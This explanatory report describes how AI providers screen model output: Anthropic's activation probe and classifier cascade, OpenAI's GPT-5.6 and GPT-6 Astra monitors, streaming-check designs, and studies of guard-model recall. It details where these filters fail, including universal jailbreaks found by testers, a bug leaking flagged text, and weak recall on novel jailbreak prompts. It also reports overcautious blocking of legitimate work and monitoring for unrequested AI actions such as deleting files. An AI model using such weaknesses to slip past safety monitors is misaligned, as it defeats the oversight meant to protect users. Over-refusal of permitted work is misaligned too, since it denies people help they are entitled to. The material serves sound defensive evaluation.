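Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations at one token, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights, and *b* is a constant that training also sets. The logistic function in the second line turns the raw score *z*, which can be any number, into the estimated probability *p* that the exchange is harmful. A *z* of 0 gives a *p* of 0.5, a *z* of 3 gives about 0.95, and a *z* of −3 gives about 0.05.

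Running a probe takes very little arithmetic by the standards of language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

With this formula alone, one odd token could set off a false alarm, so the researchers average *z* over 16 consecutive tokens. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 6, the last alone would give a probability of 99.8%, but the average is about −3.4, which gives 3%. A run of high scores still raises the average enough to trigger a flag. In their tests, 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer windows. When they run the probe, they use a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires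 storing only one number between tokens.

Training the probe raised another difficulty because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmless exchange and one that ends with instructions for making a nerve agent may begin with the same three paragraphs of ordinary chemistry. If training penalised errors equally at every token, and the two kinds of exchange were equally common, the probe would learn to score those paragraphs at about 0.5, even though they are harmless.

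The researchers solved this by giving the most suspicious tokens the most weight in the penalty:

weight of token *t* = exp(*s*ₜ / *τ*) / (sum of exp(*s* / *τ*) over all scored tokens)

In this formula, *s*ₜ is the averaged score at token *t*, and *τ* controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Anthropic set *τ* to 1. If an exchange had three scored tokens, with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third token would get 99.8% of the weight.

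With this formula, the probe receives almost no penalty for giving a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful exchange, as long as it gives a high score where the harm appears. The formula heavily penalises even one confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. This suits a service that stops an answer at the first flag, because a false alarm anywhere cuts off the rest of the answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attacks had never appeared in the training data. It stopped more attacks than the small classifier and nearly as many as the large one. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used every layer of the model, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers. The probe also performed worse without the averaging or the weighting. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the conventional classifiers did, which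 is a good reason not to let it block answers alone.

### Anthropic's finished system

In the finished system, a probe monitors Claude's activations throughout every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The service then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

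Both inputs are raw scores like *z* rather than probabilities, so they can be negative. Suppose the probe gives a chemistry student's question a score of 2, which is fairly suspicious, and the classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. The classifier slightly outweighs the probe, and the threshold determines whether the student gets an answer.

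Anthropic keeps the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the attack data, combining the probe with the large classifier stopped more attacks than combining the large and small classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for that experiment using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

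From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it scored the traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the classifier cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

In the units used earlier, the probe uses almost no computation, and the classifier checks 55 of every 1,000 requests at three units each. The total is 165 units, about an eighth of the first cascade's 1,300, which agrees with the reduction Anthropic reports. The company estimates that running the system on all Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would add roughly 1% to the computation required.

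The following table compares the four designs. Computing cost is relative to the separate classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe with classifier (finished system) | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

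The finished system saves a great deal of computing power, but the evidence that it is also the hardest to break is much weaker. Its rate of 0.00505 vulnerabilities per thousand queries comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. If the system were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many queries. Assuming the queries are independent, they would find one or none nearly half the time. The test therefore gives little reason to think that the probe made the system more robust, but also no sign that using so much less computing power made it less robust.

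Conditions also changed between tests. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000 before testing the two-stage cascade. The four systems protected three different Claude models.

Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the finished system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They had also found none for the two-stage cascade that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A clean result from the programme is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a system would hold up against a determined expert.

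Bugs in the surrounding software can also let harmful output through, even when the classifier works. In the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to such a bug. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but the service sent the tester up to 128 more tokens afterward.

### What the 0.05% measures

*Constitutional Classifiers++* defines the 0.05% flag rate as the proportion of all queries refused, so it includes any flagged requests that really were harmful. Anthropic's announcement instead describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate.

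The difference matters less for ordinary users than for judging the filter's accuracy. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, the share of requests flagged, and it is lower if some of those requests were real attempts to get help with a weapon. But of the 500 requests flagged in every million, all could be mistakes or none could be, and the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests the system missed.

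Anthropic's announcement also claims an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but this compares two different measurements. For the first system, Sharma and colleagues measured how much adding the classifiers increased the share of refusals in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The increase was 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Those classifiers also covered only chemical weapons.

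The 0.073% in the table is the flag rate for a later version of the same two-classifier design, built for all four kinds of weapon, in its first week of live use. The finished system's flag rate is about 32% lower than that, but higher than the rates for the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. This comparison is approximate, because the paper's appendix attributes all the rates in the table to the first week after deployment, while its main text attributes the 0.05% to the month of shadow deployment. The finished system needs far less computation than the earlier ones, but the drop in blocked answers will probably be much smaller than 87%.

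### OpenAI's checks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cascade that scans messages in every conversation with any of the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. A fast classifier checks only whether the content relates to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a safety reasoner, a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoner identifies which threat on OpenAI's list the answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

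OpenAI's first check therefore sorts exchanges by subject, while Anthropic's probe sorts them by how suspicious they look. A student's question about how vaccines work would probably be sent on to OpenAI's reasoner, but ideally would not trigger Anthropic's probe. OpenAI's first check should miss less because recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intent. But the reasoner, which uses more compute, must then process many harmless exchanges about biology and programming.

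For Sol and Terra, OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which work on the same principle as Anthropic's probe. Some help identify the subject. Others, which OpenAI reserves for higher-risk uses, detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. When they detect such signs, the service pauses the text on the user's screen while the reasoner checks it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

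Activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains and adjusts these classifiers separately for each model. A conventional classifier works on text, so providers can in principle reuse it unchanged with a new model.

The reasoner also blocks some help that has legitimate uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing a toxin, and searching for software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Researchers and security specialists can apply for looser settings, and OpenAI vets their profession beforehand, outside the filter. It still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

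### How much OpenAI's monitor catches

OpenAI measured the system's recall on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The set combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that the company's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not yet appeared in use. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples.

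| Recall | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone, which suggests that a case counts as caught if the system flags either one. If so, checking prompts as well as answers catches about five percentage points more cases in biology than checking answers alone. In cybersecurity it adds less than one point, because the two checks mostly miss the same cases. A likely reason is that much cybersecurity work is dual-use. A request to find a program's flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the owner or an attacker, and so does the answer.

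The system missed nearly one in five cybersecurity cases, but OpenAI chose these cases because they were hard, and the system probably catches a larger share of blatant requests. The test therefore does not measure what share of all harmful requests gets through in practice. OpenAI also reports the recall figures without a false positive rate for the same test, so readers cannot tell how many harmless requests it had to block to achieve them.

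OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Better detection or a lower threshold for blocking could explain the increase. The company describes its approach as conservative and acknowledges that it inconveniences harmless users. Those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

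For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that both are less likely to fail on the same request. If both were trained on the same examples, they would probably share gaps.

### Testing GPT-5.6 against jailbreaks

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the most effective one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, close to the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The model's training to refuse gave almost no protection against this attack, so nearly all the protection came from the filters. The zero result applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about and had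 worked to stop.

Four private firms also tested the safeguards, and OpenAI addressed everything they found before launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

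Unlike real attackers, the institute's testers could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they got the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Even so, their finding new jailbreaks in every round suggests that OpenAI was blocking individual methods faster than it was fixing the weaknesses behind them.

Neither group tested both systems under the same conditions, so these results don't show that Anthropic's system is stronger. Anthropic's figures come mainly from a reward programme on weapons questions, and the institute's come from specialists with inside information working on cybersecurity.

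### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of cybersecurity risk. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes the same basic filter as for GPT-5.6 Sol, with activation classifiers, subject classifiers and a safety reasoner. OpenAI mostly changed the model and other safeguards around the filter.

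OpenAI put much of its effort into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests and the monitoring uses more context, so two people can send Astra the same request and get different results.

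A new monitor looks for actions by the model that the user never asked for, such as deleting files or sending private data somewhere. It examines the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a task. Because it runs while the model works, a harmful action can happen before it intervenes, so it is not strictly a form of screening.

OpenAI runs this monitor when Astra uses tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Coverage depends on which interface a developer uses. Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older interfaces, does not have the monitor because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. For some requests through the newer Responses interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

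Later in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. By late November, its *Deployment safety* page also listed documents for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber.

In Astra's pre-release testing, four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

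SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent the protected versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol biology requests that it thought they should refuse, along with harmless ones. Astra refused or blocked 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also stopped 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from about 1%. These figures combine the model's refusals with the filter's blocks, so they don't show which caused the change. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

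## How is an answer checked while it is still being written?

A service that streams its answers has to check them before they are complete. Checking the whole answer is more reliable, because an answer that opens by quoting an extremist slogan may go on to refute it. But waiting for the end can leave the user with an empty screen for several seconds.

Anthropic's probe checks an unfinished answer by scoring each token, and OpenAI's system pauses the text while a second model checks it. Developers have tried several other rules for when to release text. The rules differ in how long users wait, how much harmful text can appear before the system stops it, and how much computing the checks need.

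### Holding back all or part of the answer

The safest rule is to hold the whole answer until the check finishes. OpenAI's library for adding checks to an application does this by default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. Users never see an answer that the check flags, but they must wait for every answer to be completed and checked, and the model uses computing power to finish answers that the service then discards.

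A common compromise is to buffer the text and check each chunk before releasing it. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business do this by default for streamed answers, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains. If a chunk fails the check, the user keeps only the earlier chunks.

Larger chunks give the check more context but take longer to fill. NVIDIA, whose NeMo Guardrails software adds checks to other companies' models, suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts, and 128 tokens where speed matters more. A harmful statement can begin in one chunk and end in the next, so the default settings in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* use 200-token chunks and carry over 50 tokens from the previous chunk as context.

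The check is usually quick. Microsoft estimates that its filters add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run, so most of the delay comes from waiting for the buffer to fill. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, addresses developers' complaint that text from Microsoft's service arrives slowly and "in big chunks". It reports that some users solved this by switching to a mode that shows text before checking it.

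### Checking sentence by sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks chunks of about one sentence. While the model writes the second sentence, a small guard model checks the first along with the user's question. If the first sentence passes, the service shows it, and the guard then checks the first two sentences together while the model writes the third. Because checking and writing overlap, the user normally waits only for the first sentence and the final check.

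A guard trained only on complete answers is poor at judging unfinished ones. The researchers therefore cut answers off at different points, with more cuts around the sentence where the harm first appeared, and trained SentGuard on both the full and the partial versions. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, SentGuard then caught 89% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 61% when it was trained without the partial answers.

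Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. The researchers built one of those benchmarks using the same method as for their training data. On the other four, SentGuard caught 90.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that scores every token. The two wrongly flagged similar shares of safe answers, at 8.1% and 8.5%. On complete answers, SentGuard was about as accurate as the best existing guards.

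These figures count sentences from the start of the answer, not from the point where the harm begins. A guard can do well on them only if the harm comes early, as it often does in these benchmarks. They are weak evidence of how well a guard handles an answer that turns harmful in its tenth paragraph.

Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each check has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer. A service that checks once would stop one safe answer in 200, but with 52 independent checks it would stop 1 − 0.995⁵² of them, or about 23%. Successive checks on one answer mostly cover the same text and tend to agree, so the real increase would be smaller. Even so, a threshold that works for complete answers may be too low for streamed ones.

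### Timing a 400-word answer

In the SentGuard tests, one check took 36 milliseconds on average, and each piece of text was about 10 tokens long. The system splits text at punctuation, so many pieces are shorter than a sentence. Suppose a model writes a 400-word answer, or about 520 tokens, at 80 tokens a second, which takes 6.5 seconds. Suppose also that every check takes 36 milliseconds whatever the length of the text, that the answer turns harmful right after the 200th word, and that the guard detects the harm as soon as a check includes any of it.

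| Release rule | First text appears | Harmless answer complete | Checks | Harmful answer stopped | Words shown before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 6.54 s | 6.54 s | 1 | 6.54 s | 0 |
| Release 200-token chunks | 2.54 s | 6.54 s | 3 | 5.04 s | 154 |
| Release 10-token pieces | 0.16 s | 6.54 s | 52 | 3.41 s | 200 |

A harmless answer finishes at the same time under all three rules, because the model keeps writing during the checks. In this example, the user sees no harmful text under any of the rules. If the guard needed 20 harmful tokens to detect the problem, the user would see the first 10 of them, or about eight words, under the third rule.

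At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person needs 100 seconds to read this answer. New text therefore arrives much faster than anyone can read it, and most users would notice only the wait before the first words.

Pausing the model for each of the 52 checks would add almost 1.9 seconds. Yu and colleagues simulated shorter answers, averaging 16 pieces, and found that pausing for each check added 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model kept writing added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote faster than the guard could check, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

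Frequent checks can also need far more computing. If the guard reread the 400-word answer from the beginning at each of the 52 checks, it would process 13,780 tokens instead of 520, though it could avoid much of the extra work by storing its earlier calculations. Stopping harmful answers early offsets some of the extra computing. In the SentGuard tests, the main model generated on average 64 to 451 fewer tokens per harmful answer, depending on the benchmark.

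### Scoring every token

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate language model that scores the answer for safety at every token. It was trained to find the earliest point where an answer becomes unsafe. Its standard rule requires two unsafe scores in a row before stopping an answer, so that one odd token isn't enough.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 harmful answers, each labeled with the sentence where the harm begins. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 89.9% of the answers by the end of that sentence and 2.2% later, and it missed 7.9%. A flag on the last word of the sentence still counted as on time, so a service that showed each token as soon as it passed could display most of the harmful sentence before stopping. The harm began in the first sentence in 91% of the answers, so the test provides little evidence about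 harm that appears late.

In the SentGuard tests, the 8-billion-parameter version caught only 53% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest within two sentences. The two tests use different answers and measure timing differently, so neither figure shows how the guard would perform on a particular service's traffic.

*PGuard* (2026), from another team at Alibaba, describes a guard that needs no second language model because it reads the main model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the guard reduced the amount of text the system could produce by 0.82% to 2.26%. In the team's comparison, adding a large separate guard raised total computation to as much as 2.7 times that of the model alone.

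The most accurate version of PGuard for text answers did slightly better than Qwen3Guard-Stream, with an average F1 of 0.860 against 0.830. (F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1.) A separate, slower guard that writes out its reasoning scored 0.881.

In a replay of the harmful answers that PGuard had caught, it flagged 86.3% of them within the first tenth of the text. That figure leaves out the harmful answers PGuard missed, and it doesn't show whether the flag came before or after the harmful words.

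Like Anthropic's probe, some versions of PGuard take earlier tokens into account, which makes their scores steadier. On one benchmark, about 93% of the answers flagged by versions with moving averages had high scores for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60% to 69% for versions that scored each token separately. PGuard can also reduce computation by reporting a score only at every tenth token, which delays a flag by at most nine tokens, or about a tenth of a second at 80 tokens a second.

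### Forecasting from the opening

A guard can also estimate whether an answer will become harmful. Kavumba and colleagues at the Japanese company SB Intuitions built StreamGuard to do this.

To create its training data, they took the opening of an answer and had four language models write four continuations each. Another guard model scored the 16 completed answers for harm, from 0 to 1, and the average became the score that StreamGuard should learn to predict:

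target score = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₆) / 16

Here *h*₁ to *h*₁₆ are the 16 harm scores. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target when most of its continuations are harmless, even if the original answer turned out to be harmful. When in use, StreamGuard predicts the score directly from the text so far, without generating continuations. The guards in the team's speed test took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

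On the same 813 harmful answers, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time, flagged 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. It flagged about 22 more answers on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size and missed about 24 fewer. On safe answers that resemble harmful ones, the two guards' false positive rates were 4.5% and 4.6%. StreamGuard's lead was smaller against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which flagged 91.0% on time. StreamGuard may have had an advantage, because the guard that scored its training continuations comes from the same family as the benchmark.

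Kavumba and colleagues also trained a version on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average. It flagged 95.1% of harmful answers on time, but its false positive rate rose to 6.8%. Forecasting can stop an answer because of something the model might never write, and training on the worst continuation makes that more likely.

The following table compares the five rules.

| Release rule | Wait before the first text | Harmful text visible before a stop | Computing for the checks |
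|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | The full writing time | None, if the check catches it | One check, but the model finishes every answer |
| Release in chunks | One chunk | Any harm the check missed in earlier chunks | One check per chunk |
| Release by sentence | About one sentence | Any harm the check missed in earlier sentences | Many checks, often on overlapping text |
| Score every token | Almost none | Often part of a sentence | High for a separate guard, low for a probe |
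| Forecast from the opening | Almost none | None if the forecast comes in time | Similar to scoring every token, with costlier training |

### A guarantee for exactly stated rules

All these guards make mistakes because they estimate whether a text is harmful. A filter that looks for exact patterns can offer a firmer guarantee. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) proves that such a filter can always withhold the chunk that would complete a forbidden pattern, however the service splits the text.

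Each rule in Frost's system consists of two patterns, and the filter blocks the answer when both have appeared anywhere in it. The filter keeps track of how much of each pattern it has matched, so when a new chunk arrives, it scans only the new characters rather than the entire answer.

In Frost's example, the rule forbids an answer that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words, and the text arrives in four chunks:

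1. The chunk "color" matches for now, because the text ends there. The filter releases it, since "shape" has not appeared.
2. The next chunk is "s" followed by a space. The word is now "colors", so the match disappears, and the filter releases the chunk.
3. The third chunk is "color" followed by a space, which confirms the match. The filter releases it.
4. The fourth chunk is "shape". It completes the rule, so the filter withholds it and ends the answer.

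The filter has to decide before any more text arrives, even though the next letter might have turned "shape" into "shapes". A full rescan would make the same decision. Frost proves by induction that the two methods always agree. They start in the same state, and if they agree before a chunk, they have the same matches after reading it. Frost also found no disagreement in about 202,000 test cases.

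Keeping a fixed number of earlier characters would not be enough, because a pattern can allow any amount of text between its first and last words. Frost's filter is not always faster than repeated scanning. On a text of 16,384 characters, the filter took 30.2 milliseconds with 64-character chunks, while repeated scanning took 96.6. With 512-character chunks, the filter took 29.4 milliseconds and repeated scanning took only 12.4.

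The proof works only because each rule gives a definite yes or no for every possible string. Nobody can write such a rule for "instructions that would help someone make a poison", and Frost's filter misses paraphrases just as a word list does. The filter also releases every chunk before the one that completes a forbidden combination, so users can see most of that combination. The proof guarantees that the program applies the written rules correctly, but not that those rules cover the harmful answers.

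### Showing text before checking it

Some services show each token immediately and run the check in parallel. Users may read the text before the check finishes, so this is not strictly screening before delivery.

Microsoft calls this mode the Asynchronous Filter. The service stops the answer when the filter finds a violation, and Microsoft guarantees that the filter will flag the violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In the 400-word example, the first words would appear almost instantly. But after the answer turned harmful at the 200th word, up to 170 of the remaining 200 words could appear before the service stopped it.

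In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends the lyrics word by word, then reports protected material in a 991-character stretch it has already sent, and ends the answer.

In October 2024, the asynchronous mode was a preview for customers with special approval. It is now open to all customers, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. *Content streaming* recommends the buffered default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and creative-writing assistants, where speed matters more and the developer can remove text after showing it.

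Other companies offer the same choice with different defaults. OpenAI warns that when developers turn on streaming in its library, prohibited content "may briefly appear" before a check stops it. According to a guide on Mintlify, NVIDIA's software enables a setting named "stream_first" by default for streamed answers, which sends tokens to the user while the checks run. Users may therefore see text that fails the checks on one service but not on another, even if both advertise output checks.

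### Erasing text already on the screen

If a check finishes after the text has been shown, the service can still remove that text. Microsoft advises developers who use the asynchronous mode to build this removal into their applications, because its filter only flags the text.

In January 2025, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek deleted answers it had already begun to show users. Fortune (2025) reported that when someone asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began to write about the 1989 massacre, then replaced the answer with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan, and the answer disappeared seconds after it was generated. A separate output check running behind the display would explain this, although neither report establishes how DeepSeek's system works.

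Erased text has already reached the user's device. Researchers at Censored Planet Lab, which studies internet censorship, therefore examined five Chinese models by comparing the network traffic with what users saw on the screen. They collected 1,200 samples from 80 queries in three languages.

Deleting an answer can keep a slow reader from finishing it, but it doesn't remove screenshots or copies that users have already made. It also comes too late if another program has already acted on the text, for example by running code that the model wrote. A spoken answer can't be erased once the user has heard it.

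## How much harmful content do the filters catch?

A filter can stop only the harmful content it detects, whatever rule the service uses for releasing text. In tests by outside researchers in 2025 and 2026, guard models from large companies caught between about a fifth and four-fifths of the harmful content. Much of that variation comes from differences in the test material.

### How testers measure recall

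The most direct method is to have people label a random sample of real traffic, then count how many of the harmful items the filter flagged. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports such a test on the social network Bluesky, in which people labelled 1,000 random posts and found 27 unsafe ones. Bluesky had flagged 6 of them, a recall of 22%. But only 10 of the 27 contained the kinds of harm that Bluesky's automatic system looks for, and the system caught 6 of those, or 60%. The other 17 were left to human moderators, who mostly see what users report.

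Samples like this contain few harmful items, so they give only a rough estimate of recall. If a filter catches 6 of the 10 harmful items in a sample, its true recall could be anywhere between about 26% and 88%. Chatbot traffic is even harder to sample. At the rate of self-harm prompts in OpenAI's 2022 data, reviewers would have to read about 67,500 prompts to find 27 examples. Outsiders also rarely have access to a provider's traffic.

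Most testers therefore use ready-made test sets. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven public sets into one of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. It keeps the original labels, converting each to "flag" or "do not flag". To check the conversion, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label 150 items without access to the existing labels. Their agreement with those labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That supports the conversion, though the two language models could make the same systematic errors as the guard models under test.

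Test sets also tend to leave out the hardest cases. In one of Hu's seven sets, people had rated statements about social groups from 1 to 5 for toxicity, and Hu dropped every statement rated 3. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran some of the main tests in *Lost in Moderation* only on texts on which all the labellers agreed. Filters are most likely to err on borderline texts, so recall on real traffic may be lower than in these tests.

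A high score also applies only to the definition of harm used to label the test set. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models with high recall on content labeled as threats did not necessarily do as well when given a differently worded rule.

The test sets are also public, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. A guard may then classify a test prompt correctly because it was trained on that prompt or a similar one. Two of the guards in Hu's comparison, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlaps with the test sets of the same names.

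### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the test. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall. It judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

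Young reports a drop for every model in this comparison, but the figures exaggerate it for some of them. The public prompts are a mixture of harmful and harmless, whereas 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets credit for the harmless public prompts and almost none on the new set. The published percentages contain enough information to estimate recall separately for each set:

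| Guard model | Recall, all harmful prompts | Harmless prompts misjudged | Estimated recall, public prompts | Estimated recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 8.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 8.2% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 12.0% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 34.3% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2% | 4.1% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
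| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(The estimates are ranges because Young does not give each guard's results on the ten harmless new prompts.)

On the new prompts, all six guards caught roughly half of the harmful requests or fewer. The three best guards lost between about 40% and two-thirds of their recall, and the guard with the best public score was no longer near the top. Llama Guard 3 8B lost little or no recall, although Young reports that its accuracy fell by 26 percentage points.

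Training on the public prompts would explain this pattern, but so would the difficulty of the new prompts, which Young wrote to be hard to detect. Young acknowledges that the test cannot separate the two explanations. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and Young's breakdown of the prompts by source adds up to 1,545 instead of 1,445. The drop for the top three is far too large to be explained by the margin of error or the discrepancy in the count.

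Some guard models failed to return a verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. A service that uses such a guard has to decide whether to block or allow a request when it gets no verdict. Accuracy could also depend on how the instructions were worded. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven versions of the instructions, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

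Some of the same models did much better in Hu's test. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5% of the harmful items, so its recall was about 66%, three times what Young found. ShieldGemma-9B missed 50.2%. Hu left one of the seven sets out of this comparison because it covers whether actions are immoral, which these guards are not designed to judge. The four guards in the test had lower false positive rates than the 32.9% average for six general-purpose language models doing the same job.

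The test material probably explains most of the difference. About three-quarters of Young's harmful prompts come from jailbreak collections, while Hu's items are mostly ordinary harmful content. A developer evaluating Llama Guard 3 first needs to decide which kind of content the product is likely to receive.

### Commercial services and coded hate

Young tested only models that anyone can download, because the terms of commercial services restrict adversarial testing. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services with more than five million queries, but they tested hate speech, not jailbreaks. Their material included 50,000 online comments, half explicitly hateful and half harmless, and 33,000 texts from a collection that focuses on implicit hate, also half harmless. Implicit hate demeans a group through stereotypes, sarcasm or insinuation, without slurs or threats.

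| Service | Recall, explicit | False positives, explicit | Recall, implicit | False positives, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 91.9% | 7.5% | 74.9% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 98.2% | 58.4% | 77.6% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 71.9% | 20.4% | 58.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4% | 17.1% | 46.6% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 79.1% | 3.3% | 45.0% | 21.8% |

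Every service caught less of the implicit hate, and OpenAI's service and Perspective each missed more than half of it. Google's service has the highest recall in both columns, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless texts, so its high recall is weak evidence that it can recognise hate.

The same weakness appears in language models that act as moderators. One of Hu's items reads "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". It contains no slur, and OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, let it through. Hartmann and colleagues also found that hate against disabled people often went undetected.

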